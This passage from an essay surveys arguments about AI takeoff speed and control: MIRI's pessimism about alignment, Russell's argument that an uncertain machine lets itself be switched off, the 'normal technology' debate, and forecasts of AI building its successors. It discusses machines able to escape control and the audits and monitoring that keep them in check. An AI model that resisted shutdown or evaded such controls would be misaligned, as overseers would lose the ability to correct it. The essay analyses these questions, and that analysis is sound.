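The speed of progress still matters to another of their claims, that people will get only one try. They argue that engineers can test methods of control only on machines too weak to escape, and must then rely on those methods with a machine strong enough to escape. As with Bostrom's argument, this is a much greater problem if capability jumps suddenly. Clara Collier complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's case still depended on such a jump, but that they barely argued for one.

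In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its new aim was an international agreement to stop work on machines smarter than people. Ng had said in 2015 that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem. MIRI had become similarly pessimistic about the research, but it concluded that people should therefore not build the machines.

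Russell continued to look for a technical solution. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. If it carries out the plan regardless, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it lets the owner stop it, and the owner does so only when the plan is harmful, the expected value is 8.

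The safety in Russell's proposal comes from the machine's uncertainty about whether its plan is good, because a machine that was certain would gain nothing by waiting for its owners' approval. Safety also depends on the owners recognizing a harmful plan, which becomes less likely as plans get more complicated. The proposal doesn't assume any particular takeoff speed. Russell also signed the 2023 pause letter.

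### The old arguments in new hands

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential recent statement of the critics' case in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to transform the economy over decades. They argued that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and that the later steps are limited by how fast institutions change. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to reorganize their buildings and workflows to suit the new motors.

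In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on much of what the earlier critics had said. Like Kelly, they rejected a single scale of intelligence. Like Walsh in 2026, they separated intelligence from power, which they defined as the ability to change one's environment. They argued that people's power comes largely from their tools, and that AI is another such tool. They also set out a program for staying in control through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system may do, which the critics of 2016 and 2017 had mostly lacked.

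They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments of 2026 came close to testing this, since the AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. But giving away part of a £1 bonus may not be against anyone's interests, so the prediction has not yet been refuted.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and other professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. An intelligence explosion also needs only one industry to adopt AI quickly, and AI companies are the least likely to hesitate. The comparison with electricity is therefore a much stronger forecast for hospitals and factories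 than for AI research.

That November, people from both sides published a joint statement in *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became much more general, and that a very strong general AI built and deployed within a few years would not be normal at all. They still disagreed, mostly about whether such an AI was coming soon.

Other writers have applied the old objections to self-improvement itself. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, from June 2026, predicted that a self-improving AI would face speed limits, at least at first. Building a model involves many specialists, and a machine that writes excellent code may still be unable to negotiate for a collection of undigitized scientific papers. The article also gave a reason to be cautious about this argument, which is Chollet's point about bottlenecks. Designing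 algorithms had looked like one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepted that AI systems were starting to build themselves but denied that automating AI research was enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated laboratory might keep raising its test scores without making a machine that was better at everything else. Reed's argument is similar to Kelly's, but it allows for a machine that improves very fast at whatever its makers can score.

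Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but he wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". Introducing Naam's essay in September 2026, the blogger Noah Smith wrote that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion. In Noahpinion's November overview, Smith doubted that people should be spending so much time on the explosion. Walsh had said much the same in 2016, when he denied that machine intelligence would run away but still wanted people to start preparing for machines smarter than themselves.
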